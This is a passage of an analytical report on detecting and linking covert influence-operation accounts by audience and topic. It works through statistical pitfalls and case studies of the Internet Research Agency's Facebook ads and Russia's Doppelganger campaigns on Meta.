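In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, one operator runs 100 and the rest are independent. The accounts form 49,995,000 pairs, of which 4,950 are true links, so the prior odds that a pair is linked are about 1 to 10,100.

If the pair score, at some threshold, catches 80% of the true links and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, it flags 3,960 true links and about 499,900 false ones, for a precision of 0.8%. A flag multiplies the odds of a link by 80, but it would have to multiply them by about 10,100 to reach even odds. With the same recall, that would require a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 12,600.

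One remedy is to compare fewer pairs. If other evidence, such as creation in the same week, narrowed the 10,000 accounts to 500 that still included the operator's 100, only 124,750 pairs would remain. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would rise to 77%.

This only works if the other evidence is of a different kind from the evidence used in the score. If the analyst narrows the accounts by topic, keeping the 500 that talk most about the wind farm, the remaining false pairs are the ones that are hardest to rule out with a topic-based score. The false-alarm rate could then be many times higher than 1%, and most of the gain in precision would disappear.

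### From pairs to groups

The last step is to join high-scoring pairs into groups. The simplest rule is to link the accounts in each of these pairs and group all connected accounts together. If the teacher is linked to the mother and the mother is linked to the news page, all three form one group.

Under that rule, one false link can merge two unrelated groups. If two firms each run 100 accounts, there are 10,000 pairs with one account from each firm, and a false link in any of those pairs would combine the firms into one group of 200. A safer rule merges two groups only if the average score across all the pairs between them is high. This rule would also be less likely to add the student to a group because she happened to resemble one account, although it could still add her if she resembled all of them.

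### When two operators look the same

Even a perfect version of this tool would have limits that come from the evidence and not from the modelling.

Suppose operators A and B run all the accounts under examination, and each account's description is an independent draw from its operator's distribution, f_A or f_B. If one operator runs both accounts in a pair, the probability of their descriptions, xᵢ and xⱼ, is f_A(xᵢ)f_A(xⱼ) or f_B(xᵢ)f_B(xⱼ). If different operators run them, it is f_A(xᵢ)f_B(xⱼ) or f_B(xᵢ)f_A(xⱼ). When both operators have the same distribution, f, all four products equal f(xᵢ)f(xⱼ), so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the score is 0. Using more posts for each description doesn't change this result. The result also holds if B is a crowd of genuine opponents of the wind farm, each running one account, instead of a firm.

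This is dangerous in practice because the tool could still look excellent in a test. Suppose the 10,000 accounts include the operator's 100 and 100 genuine opponents with the same distribution of audiences and topics. A model that recognised only the cause, but did so perfectly, would link all 200 accounts to one another. Of those 19,900 links, 4,950 would be correct, a precision of 25%. Yet the model's AUC over all pairs of the 10,000 accounts would be above 0.999, because nearly all the pairs without a shared operator include someone who doesn't care about turbines. The AUC over pairs of the 200 accounts that matter would be 0.5.

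Real distributions are rarely identical, so the ratio will usually differ somewhat from 1. But in at least one documented case, apparent links disappeared once researchers compared similar accounts. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a claim that thirteen states had been coordinating their operations on Twitter. It used data on 26 campaigns and on genuine users who had discussed the same topics over the same period.

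They tested whether accounts from two states' operations resembled each other, or interacted, more than genuine users in the same conversations did, and no pair of states passed. Russia, China and Iran had seemed to be working together, based on a count of the hashtags, links and retweets their accounts had in common. The Qatari operation and the joint Egyptian and Emirati one had seemed connected through retweets and replies, but the p-values were 0.49 and 0.44, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

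This shows how much apparent coordination can come from a shared subject, but it doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. Pantè and colleagues selected the genuine users by hashtag, which they acknowledge can define a conversation too broadly or too narrowly.

### When one operator looks like several

The opposite problem arises with influence-for-hire firms, which run covert campaigns for several paying clients. One client may want to stop a wind farm and another to sell a diet pill, so the accounts that serve them will have little in common.

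Let q be the chance that two of the firm's accounts serve the same client, and let R be the likelihood ratio for "same client" against "different clients". If accounts that serve different clients look as unlike as accounts from different operators, the ratio for "same operator" is

qR + (1 − q)

Suppose the firm has five clients and runs 20 accounts for each. Then q is 19 ÷ 99, or 0.19. If two of the firm's accounts look nothing alike, R is close to 0 and the whole expression is about 0.81, which is slight evidence against a true link. A tool that perfectly grouped the accounts by client would find 950 of the firm's 4,950 true links (19% recall) and would report five separate operators.

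A platform that wants to remove the accounts could still use those five groups. But the investigator wouldn't learn that one firm ran all the accounts. To find that out, the investigator would need something the accounts share for reasons unrelated to the client, such as a payment trail or a work schedule.

### What it costs to hide an audience and a topic

The best argument for using audience and topics anyway is that a campaign needs both. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, explain why a campaign's accounts should post about similar topics. An operation exists to change what people believe, so its accounts eventually have to promote or attack particular beliefs, and because they coordinate, they will tend to concentrate on the same ones.

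An operator can hide its topic among unrelated posts, though. Cosine similarity, a common measure of overlap, runs from 0 for no shared topics to 1 for identical mixes. It is 0.75 between the invented news page (60% wind farm, 25% crime and 15% football) and another account with 60% wind farm and 40% health. If the operator adds recipes to one account and motoring to the other until this filler makes up 80% of each account's output, the similarity falls to 0.02. The operator keeps all its wind-farm posts but has to publish five times as many posts in total. The extra posts used to require a lot of paid work, but the operator can now generate them for a larger language-model bill.

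A careless operator could make the two accounts easier to link by diluting both with the same filler. If both used recipes, for example, their similarity would rise to 0.99. Filler may also make an account less effective at reaching local voters, because people who follow it for recipes may live anywhere, and a platform that learns to show it to cooks may stop showing it to those voters. That could be expensive for an operator who pays for reach.

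An analyst can also ignore the filler and compare only the posts about the wind farm. This recovers some of the signal but discards the topic mix, leaving only the arguments each account makes within that one debate.

A bigger weakness of the argument from necessity is that it applies to the campaign as a whole and not to each account. The operator has to reach the region's voters somehow, but no single account has to reach all of them. The teacher can reach the pensioners, and the mother can reach the parents. If the operator divides the voters this way, a score that compares two accounts at a time might show little resemblance between their audiences.

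A trait that is hard to hide is useful for linking accounts only if most innocent people lack it, and the wind farm's genuine opponents have it. Smith, Ehrett and Warren acknowledge that people with similar interests and opinions may well push the same set of narratives, so they added another requirement.

### The closest existing design

Smith, Ehrett and Warren look for accounts that share both a message and a set of traits unrelated to the message. For example, many real people use the hashtag #xinjiang and many have an empty profile, but a cluster of accounts that do both at unusual rates is harder to explain by chance. The method is unsupervised, so it needs no examples of known operation accounts, and it uses only the posts on one topic and basic profile information.

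They chose five traits, which they call flags:

- a profile with no description
- fewer than 100 tweets in total
- text that several accounts had duplicated many times
- posting through unusual software
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day

They used hashtags to represent narratives. A topic can contain thousands of hashtags, so they kept the 40 whose users had one of the flags at the most anomalous rates. They adjusted for the number of users, because a high rate among two users is weaker evidence than the same rate among 200.

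A statistical model then sorts the accounts into four clusters. It starts from the assumption that one cluster is very large and behaves like the general population, while the others are tiny and may have much higher rates of some flags and hashtags. For each account, it calculates

p(cluster | flags, hashtags) ∝ p(flags, hashtags | cluster) × p(cluster)

and the probability of belonging to one of the small clusters serves as the suspicion score. The large cluster does much the same job as a "none of these" option. Results varied a lot from one run to the next, so they averaged 20 runs for most topics and 40 for the smallest.

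They tested the method on Twitter posts about four topics, mixed with posts from five operations that Twitter had traced to China, Iran and Russia. The scores in the table below are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would give a score equal to the operation accounts' share of all accounts.

| | Xinjiang, 2021 | Hong Kong, 2020 | US debates, 2020 | Black Lives Matter, 2016 |
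|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts' share | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Flags only | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Hashtags only | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Both, trained on the true answers | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The combination beat either kind of evidence alone on every topic, and by a wide margin for Hong Kong. The version published in 2025 adds a comparison with two existing unsupervised methods, and the combination did much better than both on all four topics. But its scores range from 0.13 to 0.90. A score of 0.90 would make it a very good tool, while a score of 0.13 means that most of the accounts it flags are innocent.

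The hashtags-only row is the most relevant to audience and topics, and its results are not encouraging. Using only the hashtags an account posted worked far better than guessing but never scored above 0.25. Even that score may be too high, because the flags had helped to choose which hashtags went into the model. The large gains came from adding traits of the accounts themselves. Those traits did not include audience, so the test doesn't show whether audience would have added anything that the hashtags had not already captured.

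The flags also suit an older kind of operation. A language model can easily fill in a profile description and avoid duplicate text, which would remove two of the five flags. An analyst would need new traits to replace them.

Most of the test concerned detection, but the Xinjiang data contained two separate Chinese operations, which allowed a small test of linking. In one run, the model put the two operations in different clusters and identified all 89 accounts of the smaller one with no false alarms. Smith, Ehrett and Warren picked that run by hand because it separated the two. They write that distinguishing campaigns with similar tactics on the same topic would take a larger and more discriminating set of flags and narratives.

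## Russian ads of 2015 to 2017 that addressed opposing audiences

The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the Reddit accounts mentioned earlier, also bought thousands of Facebook ads while posing as American activists. The ads and their targeting settings are now public, so researchers can examine one hidden operator's audiences and topics instead of guessing at them.

People did this work years before language models could have done it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the agency, it had an office of about 400 employees in 2015, who worked 12-hour shifts. Managers assigned the day's opinions as "technical tasks". One employee had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments per shift. The non-political posts, on subjects like baking cakes, are an early example of filler that hides an account's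 real topic, and the agency had to pay someone to write it.

### What the public data contain

Facebook's security chief disclosed the ads in September 2017. The company had found about $100,000 of spending on roughly 3,000 ads, connected to about 470 fake accounts and pages (Stamos, 2017). Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published the full set in May 2018. Their *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online* lists 3,393 ads purchased, which more than 11.4 million Americans saw, but 3,519 ads released, because Facebook identified more later. Facebook's own account, *Hard Questions* (Schrage, 2017), reports that half of the ads cost less than $3 and that about a quarter never reached anyone.

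Each entry gives the ad's image and text, the page it led to, its targeting formula, its cost in roubles, its impressions and clicks, and its creation and end dates. The entries therefore show whom the agency chose to target, but give impressions only as a total. The Swiss data are almost the reverse, since they describe the people who saw each ad but not those the party selected. Having the targeting formula helps in studying the operator, because Facebook's delivery system did not influence it.

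The ads were a small part of the agency's work. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted over 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts, and put the agency's operating costs at around $1.25 million a month. A page's ads may therefore be a poor guide to its full audience.

### The Houston protests

Heart of Texas was a Facebook page that promoted Texan secession and posted often about guns and barbecue. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that the page advertised a rally against the "Islamification" of Texas for noon on 21 May 2016, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Another page, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time.

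The agency ran both pages from its St Petersburg headquarters. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Heart of Texas eventually had over 250,000 followers and United Muslims of America over 325,000, and that advertising the two events cost $200 in total. According to Kruzel (2017), nearly 15,000 people saw the ads. Neither page's ads mentioned the opposing protest.

The local television station KHOU reported about a dozen people at the anti-Muslim rally, while a local organiser counted about 135 at the opposing one. Many of those 135 may have come for reasons unrelated to the Russian page. One of them, Chris Martin, told the San Antonio Current that he had never seen the page's event. He came because of an invitation that a real Houstonian had created for an event with the same name, place and time.

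### Where a model would probably put the two pages

No published study found so far has run an audience-and-topic model on these two pages, so what follows is inference. If an analyst in 2016 had had full data on both pages and on genuine groups with similar causes, Heart of Texas would probably have looked most like real Texan secessionists and gun-rights groups, and United Muslims of America most like real Muslim civil-rights groups. The combined score for the two pages would then have counted as evidence that different operators ran them. A classifier that could answer only Republican or Democrat would probably have put one page in each party.

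The result could depend on how the analyst defines a topic. Capozzi's label "Immigration & Asylum" covers ads on both sides of that debate, and a similar label for Islam would cover both Houston ads. Labels that broad might make the two pages look related, but the pages would look just as related to every genuine group that argued about Islam. The real Houstonian's event would also still match United Muslims of America far better than Heart of Texas did.

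Some evidence indicates that the agency's pages blended in with genuine ones. Facebook officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the company's recommendation system had sometimes suggested the agency's content to people who followed similar pages. A recommendation system has a different purpose from a linking tool, but both rely on similarities between audiences.

A model might do better with the agency's pages for Black Americans. Research led by DiResta for the Senate found that the agency had aimed dozens of pages and accounts at them, compared with one or two for other ethnic and religious groups. Many of these could plausibly have matched one another in audience and topics. They would also have matched the pages of genuine Black activists, but every ad in the House data came from the agency, so the data can't be used to measure how often. A fair test would need genuine groups'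 targeting settings from the same years, but the dataset that Meta opened to approved researchers starts in August 2020.

### Sorting the ads into campaigns

In *Senator, We Sell Ads*, Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018) first tried to group these ads by subject using only their text. A topic model produced 50 overlapping topics and missed broad subjects such as immigration. The text could also mislead without its context, as with an ad about "the blue gang", which meant the police.

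They then turned to the interests the agency had selected for targeting, and gave each pair of interests a similarity score:

similarity = α × closeness in meaning + (1 − α) × (ads using both interests ÷ ads using the rarer one)

Dutt and colleagues measured closeness in meaning with a language tool that represents words as lists of numbers. They set α to 0.9, connected interests that scored above 0.9, and used a clustering algorithm to group the connected interests into nine campaigns. Each ad joined the campaign that contained most of its interests. The researchers placed ads without listed interests by hand and split some large groups, ending with 21 campaigns.

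The number of campaigns depends partly on the settings chosen. Other settings produced anywhere from two or three groups to 40 or 50. With α at 0.9, the score depended mostly on what the interests meant and only slightly on how the agency tended to combine them, so the method sorted by subject, as intended. Dutt and colleagues assumed that one organisation had placed all the ads.

Finally, they labelled each campaign by the party whose supporters it seemed to address. Entertainment, with 159 ads, got no party.

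| | "Democrat" campaigns | "Republican" campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 1,976 | 404 |
| Spending | $55,600 | $36,000 |
| Impressions | 31.0 million | 8.7 million |
| Clicks per 100 impressions | 9.7 | 7.4 |

The "Texas" campaign, with 35 ads, is labeled Republican, and the "Islam" campaign, with 56 ads supporting American Muslims, is labeled Democratic. These labels don't reliably show what the agency wanted. Some of its material for left-leaning audiences urged people not to vote, or to vote for someone other than Hillary Clinton, according to research cited by the Senate Intelligence Committee. An analyst who inferred the agency's allegiance from the audience for that material would have concluded the opposite of the truth.

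A tool that linked ads by subject would miss most of the links between the agency's ads, according to a rough calculation from the campaign sizes. The 2,539 ads that Dutt and colleagues sorted into 21 campaigns form about 3.2 million pairs, all of them true links because the agency was behind every ad. A tool that sorted the ads perfectly and linked only those in the same campaign would find 25% of these links. Nine-tenths of the links it found would be within the Black Lives Matter campaign, which had 1,206 ads. Among the remaining ads, it would find only 9% of the links. The figures for pages would be different, since one page can place ads in several campaigns, but a tool for linking accounts would face the same difficulty wherever an operator gave each page its own subject.

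### How precisely the agency targeted people

*On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018) examined the targeting of 905 "high impact" ads, which were in the top tenth for cost, impressions, clicks or click rate. Of these, 895 targeted people by attributes such as age, location and interests. Most targeting formulas (78%) combined at least two interests or behaviours, and the longest had 39 attributes. Interests in African-American history and the civil rights movement were the most common, appearing in 295 ads.

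Accounts differ on how sophisticated this targeting was. Ribeiro and colleagues call the formulas "very complex", while Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the Senate that the targeting was "relatively rudimentary". Both descriptions have some basis. One formula contained 13 interests, including Islam, Ramadan and Islamism, but they presumably described much the same people. The agency made little use of Facebook's more advanced tools. Schrage reports that about 1% of the ads targeted people who had visited the advertiser's website or liked its page, or people similar to them. None used a list of names or email addresses.

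The targeting also narrowed over time. The Benton Institute's *Release of Thousands of Russia-Linked Facebook Ads Shows How Propaganda Sharpened* reports that early ads targeted broad groups, even all Facebook users in the United States, and that ads from 2017 targeted people within a set radius. An audience profile built from the 2015 ads might not have fitted the 2017 ads.

Ribeiro and colleagues estimated whom the formulas covered by entering them into Facebook's advertising tools without running any ads. They then subtracted each group's share of American Facebook users from its share of the estimated audience. If African-Americans made up 40% of an ad's audience and about 15% of all users, the difference would be roughly 0.25. The difference exceeded 0.15 for African-Americans in 52% of the ads and for liberals in 41%. These figures describe the people who qualified to see an ad at the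 time of the study, who may have differed from the people who actually saw it.

The team also showed 485 of the ads, all from before the 2016 election, to 2,886 Americans in three surveys. One survey asked whether people would report an ad to the platform, another whether they approved of it, and the third whether it contained false claims. For each ad, the researchers measured the gap between the average liberal and conservative answers, as a fraction of the largest possible gap. The average gap was 0.34 for approval, 0.24 for reporting and 0.17 for false claims. About a fifth of the ads had gaps above 0.5.

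The agency generally aimed its ads at people who would like them. Liberals tended to approve more of ads whose audiences leaned more liberal (a correlation of 0.41), and conservatives tended to approve more of ads whose audiences leaned more conservative (0.32). The targeted groups were also a little less likely to report the ads (correlations of −0.17 and −0.15). This targeting helps explain how the ads avoided complaints, but it does little to distinguish the agency from a genuine activist, who also wants to reach people who agree.

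Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that Facebook should prioritise ads with very narrow audiences or very high click rates for human review. The median click rate among the agency's ads was 10.8%, against an average of 0.9% for Facebook ads across industries. These signals could help with detection, although the 0.9% comes from businesses such as shops and gyms, and a popular political group might also have a much higher click rate. Neither signal would show that two pages had the same owner.

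### What could have linked the pages

Payment is the obvious clue. The agency paid in roubles for 2,539 of the 2,600 ads that reached anyone, or 98%. That share overstates how useful the currency was as a clue, because Facebook had used it to help find the ads. Schrage says the overwhelming majority of advertisers who pay in roubles do nothing wrong. But very few of them can have claimed to be Texan secessionists, so the currency and the claimed identity together were a stronger clue than the currency alone. Stretch conceded that there were "signals we missed" at a Senate hearing covered in The Quint's *US Senate Grills FB on Russian Money Used to Buy US Election*.

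A shared currency is also weaker evidence than a shared payment account, and an operator can disguise either. Fortune (2018) reports that an indictment accused the agency's staff of opening PayPal accounts with stolen American identities and using the accounts to pay for political ads.

A security team investigated the accounts by hand and concluded that they were affiliated with one another. Schrage doesn't say exactly what connected them, and Facebook kept the details private to avoid helping others escape detection.

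Timing could also have helped, because two pages with opposite politics may still share staff who work the same hours. Researchers at Clemson University noticed that the agency's Twitter operation switched between left-wing and right-wing accounts from one hour to the next. A single coincidence, such as two opposing rallies at noon, is much weaker evidence, because a counter-protest has to take place at the same time as the protest.

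Reused targeting lists may not reveal a shared author, because Facebook's advertising tools suggested further interests to anyone who entered one. Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 64% of the targeting formulas they examined included at least three interests that the tool could have suggested. Two unrelated advertisers who both started with "Islam" could have ended up with much the same list. Shared lists are also unlikely to link pages that addressed opposing audiences, since Heart of Texas had little reason to use the list that suited United Muslims of America.

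A better clue was the website musicfb.info, which invited visitors to install a browser extension that reportedly spammed their friends. Several of the agency's pages promoted it, in about 3% of all the ads. Supporting the same cause would not easily explain why pages linked to the same obscure website. But the link could connect only the pages that promoted it, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't name Heart of Texas or United Muslims of America among them.

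Outsiders could see very little of this while the pages were active. In October 2017, Facebook was still building its public ad archive.

| Evidence | Outsiders in 2016 | Outsiders after the House release |
|---|---|---|
| Payment currency | No | Yes |
| Payment accounts and login records | No | No |
| Targeting lists | No | Yes |
| Dates of the ads | Only for ads they happened to see | Yes |
| Websites the ads promoted | Only for ads they happened to see | Yes |
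| Time and place of public events | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes ads that Facebook had already traced to the agency. An outside researcher looking for the connection in 2016 would have had mainly the pages' public posts and events, which the agency had designed to look like the work of two different groups.

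## Doppelganger and related Russian ad campaigns on Meta

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that Meta has tracked since 2022. It is named after its websites, which imitate those of real news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. It has changed its audiences and subjects over time, whereas the Internet Research Agency gave different pages different audiences.

Meta has described the operation's audiences and topics at several points over four years, so we can ask whether a model trained on one period would have recognised the operation in the next. No published study found so far has tested this, so the judgements below about what such a model would have caught or missed are inferences. The countries, subjects and account counts come from Meta and outside researchers.

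### From sanctions to recipes

*Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (Nimmo and Torrey, 2022) reports Meta's first removal of the network, which had 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages and 29 Instagram accounts, and had spent about $105,000 on ads. Its articles criticised Ukraine and Ukrainian refugees, and argued that sanctions on Russia would backfire. *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (DFRLab, 2022) describes six of the Pages, which bought ads about Germany's coming energy crisis.

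The operation changed which countries it targeted within weeks. Between early June and mid-July 2022, it set up fake news sites for six countries, including five sites for Germany and four for the UK. From 16 July to the end of the summer, it added at least 40 more, all imitating German outlets. A model trained in June would have predicted a mixed European audience, though it might still have recognised the arguments about sanctions.

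Those arguments weren't unique to Doppelganger. Nimmo and Torrey's report also covers a Chinese network, which they say had no connection to the Russian one. Some of its accounts posed as Czechs who blamed high energy prices on their government's support for Ukraine. A model that used broad topics could easily have linked these accounts to Doppelganger, with only the difference in country as evidence against it.

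In a December 2022 update to Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, Meta named the operators as Structura, a Russian IT firm, and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian marketing and political consultancy. Leaked SDA files later gave outsiders some evidence of their own. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's ad management tool, along with earlier research that found over 8,000 of the ads. It estimates that SDA's ads earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the EU sanctioned the company in July 2023.

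The ads' topics also followed the news. *No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024) traced pro-Russian ads that more than 3,800 pages aimed at France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. In September, some ads suggested that the United States had started the war to sell weapons. By 9 October, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, new ads claimed that Ukraine's president had embezzled weapons that were then used against Israelis. In January, during the French farmers' protests, ads warned farmers about competition from Ukraine.

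A model with a single topic for "Ukraine" would probably have flagged most of these ads, along with ads from any real farmers' group that opposed Ukraine's entry into the EU. Narrower topics would have better distinguished the farmers' ads from the campaign's, but would have gone out of date within weeks.

*Unchecked Political Ads* (CheckFirst, 2024) describes at least 275 more ads that researchers found in May 2024. Italy and Poland accounted for 58% of these ads' reach, so most of it would not have fit the pattern learned by a model trained to associate the campaign with French and German audiences.

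The operators then began to hide the real subject of their ads. Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) includes a German ad that offered cheap recipes. People in Germany who clicked on it reached a fake *Cosmopolitan* article about how the war was raising food prices, while people elsewhere saw a page of nonsense. A French ad about wine and stress led to an article about President Macron's alleged plans to send soldiers to Ukraine.

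A model that read only the ads would have classified these ads as food and health content. It would have had to follow each link from the right country to find the real subject. Meta says it caught most such ads before they ran or within hours, so the disguise did not work well against a platform that had other evidence.

### Images without links, then a pause

By early 2025 the ads had become short messages printed over images, with no link. According to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), the operators had stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on its apps in mid-November and now focused on Germany, France and Israel. The main message was that the United States was an unreliable partner. A model trained on the earlier ads might have recognised the French and German audiences, but Israel and the new emphasis would have been harder to recognise.

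The operators often placed these ads from hijacked Pages, including one based in Vietnam. A linking tool that pools a hijacked Page's posts would mostly profile the previous owner. Other Pages were dormant until they ran a single ad, so there was nothing to pool.

Meta says it usually blocks Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them. An ad blocked that early has targeting settings but no audience, so a model like Capozzi's would have no audience information. Meta could still compare the settings.

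Many ads got past Meta's blocking in 2023 and 2024. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that they reached about 139,000 accounts a day in France and 37,000 in Germany, and that Meta acted on fewer than 20% of the ads. Meta counts attempts that never appear in public data, which may explain part of the disagreement about how well its blocking worked.

According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operation's activity on Meta's platforms suddenly stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. In March it returned with the same kind of high-volume image ads, now aimed at Hungary before its election. The ads claimed that Tisza, an opposition party, would harm Hungary through secret deals with Brussels. In late May the operation resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

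During the pause, a model would have had nothing to score, so it couldn't have shown whether the operators had stopped or moved to an unfamiliar audience. It would then probably have missed the Hungarian ads, because the country, language and party were all new. The operators still worked the same way, and Meta says its defences detected the ads before the election. The old model might have become useful again in May, at least for audiences.

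If the model had been retrained on the Hungarian ads, it would probably have linked Doppelganger to a separate Russian network that attacked Tisza before the same election, because it relies on audience and topics. Meta also removed that network, which had six Facebook accounts and four Pages, but doesn't connect it to Doppelganger.

The smaller network's operators had created some Pages months earlier, posted real news on them, and then renamed them all at the same time just before the campaign. The simultaneous renaming is more informative than the Pages' opposition to the same party, which wouldn't explain it.

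### The offshoots of SDA and ANO Dialog

While the main campaign continued, the organisations behind it ran smaller ones. ANO Dialog is a state-linked non-profit that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. The US Department of Justice had already attributed some of Doppelganger's early infrastructure to it, alongside SDA and Structura. Meta gives these figures for three of the offshoots:

| | SDA: fake news brands | ANO Dialog: Armenian election | ANO Dialog: opinion surveys |
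|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 10 | 25 | 69 |
| Pages | 7 | 13 | 58 |
| Instagram accounts | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Accounts following the Pages | 1,300 | 9,600 | 8,000 |
| Audience | EU and Ukraine | Armenia, and Armenians in Germany, France and the US | Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries |

A model trained on Doppelganger would have been most likely to detect the SDA network, which posted about war weariness, the cost of living and President Zelensky's legitimacy. It would probably have missed the Armenian campaign, which promoted the Strong Armenia party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan.

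The survey network was even more varied. ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm ran polls with leading questions and advertised the results as if they were reliable statistics. In the United States, the network paid for favourable articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev and surveyed Americans' opinions of him. Even a model trained on the Armenian campaign would have had little basis for linking it to the American one.

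Meta connected the campaigns in other ways. The SDA network sent people who clicked on its ads through an intermediate website and showed its pages only to people in certain countries, as Doppelganger had done in 2023 and 2024. The network also controlled the domains of two supposed local news sites. ANO Dialog used similar redirects, and one of its recent networks had outsourced work to the same contractor as Doppelganger.

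These clues vary in strength. Any operator can copy a redirect technique, but control of a particular domain is harder to explain by imitation. A shared contractor is quite a specific link, though a contractor can have several unrelated clients. Meta doesn't name the contractor or publish the records, so outsiders can't judge how close the connection was. Meta also warns that sharing an operation's links isn't enough to attribute an account to it.

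Another Russian network shows how a model might link the wrong campaigns. It had 16 Facebook accounts and 24 Pages, spent about $27,600 on ads, and targeted Ukraine, Moldova, parts of the Middle East and two African countries. Like ANO Dialog's survey network, it ran fake opinion-research pages. Meta traced it to Russian individuals, some previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, and reported no link to ANO Dialog. A model could still rate these two networks as more similar than ANO Dialog's own two campaigns.

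Meta's cases are an imperfect test, though. The company says it found the networks in this report, all of which used some generative AI, through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. If another offshoot shared only an audience and a topic with Doppelganger, Meta might never have linked it to Doppelganger. The correct author is also somewhat uncertain, because Meta believes several groups of operators have worked on the campaign.

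### The network in France and Spain

Meta describes another operation that kept its advertising separate from its political content. It was based in France and Spain and targeted people in France, Mali, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal, Cameroon, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts. It linked the operation to foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russian individuals and helping to hide the campaign's origin.

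The operators spent about $21,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars. To avoid Meta's rules on political advertising, they ran patriotic ads that did not deal with political issues. Once people had followed the Pages, the operators added political messages to their unpaid posts. In France these messages opposed Ukraine, and in the Sahel they promoted military cooperation with Moscow.

The French and Spanish operation's Pages had about 184,200 followers, or roughly 12 cents of advertising per follower. Doppelganger's Pages had about 4,000 in 2022, or $26 per follower. Not every follower came from an ad, and some may have been fake, but the people running the French and Spanish operation evidently cared more about building an audience.

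An analyst who looked only at the ads would have concluded that the topic was patriotism. The political topics were in the unpaid posts, which don't appear in the Ad Library.

The operators worked in several groups and used fake profiles, some of which they had apparently bought from account farms. They also ran the same ad images or texts at the same time as other known Russian operations. Outsiders can sometimes find such matches in the Ad Library. Because the library is public, a match could mean that one advertiser copied another, but that is less likely when the ads appear simultaneously. It could also mean that both operations used the same supplier.

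### What outsiders can see

Whether an ad's audience data become public can depend on the advertiser's honesty. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) explains that Meta identifies political ads through advertisers' own declarations, automated checks and human review. Covert advertisers have a reason not to declare theirs. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) found that many political ads from Brazil's 2018 election were missing from Meta's Ad Library, mainly because advertisers hadn't declared them.

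Bouchaud and colleagues, for the research group AI Forensics, measured how often political ads on Meta went undeclared and undetected in 16 EU countries. They labelled about 3,000 ads by hand and trained a language model to recognise political ones from their text. They applied it to 30 million ads from January and February 2024. Advertisers had not declared 66% of the political ads, and Meta had classed fewer than 5% of those as political. The rate was 22.8% in Ireland and 3.9% in Hungary.

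*Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), a conference paper on the same research, puts the overall rate at 7.7%. It also finds that more than 60% of the ads Meta did class as political fell outside the company's guidelines.

These estimates depend on the language model rarely mistaking commercial ads for political ones. Bouchaud told CNRS News that about 98% of the 30 million ads were commercial, which leaves around 600,000 political ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of the commercial ads, those errors would make up nearly half of the 600,000. A simpler check avoids most of this uncertainty. Of 293 undeclared French political ads that named President Macron, Meta had classed only 16.3% as political.

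Bouchaud and colleagues looked for coordinated campaigns by linking ads whose texts were copies, translations or rewordings of one another, then grouping the connected ads. They didn't use audiences to link them. In November 2023, 463 of the pro-Russian ads aimed at Germany used only 72 different texts. An operator with a language model could write a different text for each ad. The method might still link ads with the same meaning, but the looser the match it accepts, the more likely it is to include ads from people who simply agree with one another.

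The EU's Digital Services Act made the study possible. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of all their ads, political or not. Since August 2023, Meta's Library has included every ad aimed at people in the EU, with figures on its reach. The French and Spanish network's patriotic ads would have stayed in the Library if they had run in France, but in Mali they would have dropped out when they stopped running.

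The archive is less helpful after a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or the platform's own terms, because Article 39 then requires the archive to leave out the ad's content and the advertiser's identity. Researchers who want to study a covert campaign's topics may need to save its ads before the platform finds them. Comparing platforms is also difficult, since Bouchaud and colleagues found that X did not publish the content of its ads.

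A second EU law, the regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, unintentionally made political ads harder to study. Euronews (2025) reported that most of it would apply from 10 October 2025. Meta decided to stop accepting political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU from early that month, citing operational difficulties and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*. Google withdrew too, and Pulse-Z puts the lost spending at around €87 million a year.

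Political ads have continued to appear. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* examined 181 ads placed after the change. Meta had removed only 19 of them as political. The others had no party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government projects and the like. In 2026, the small Russian network that attacked Tisza also used undeclared political ads to reach Hungarians.

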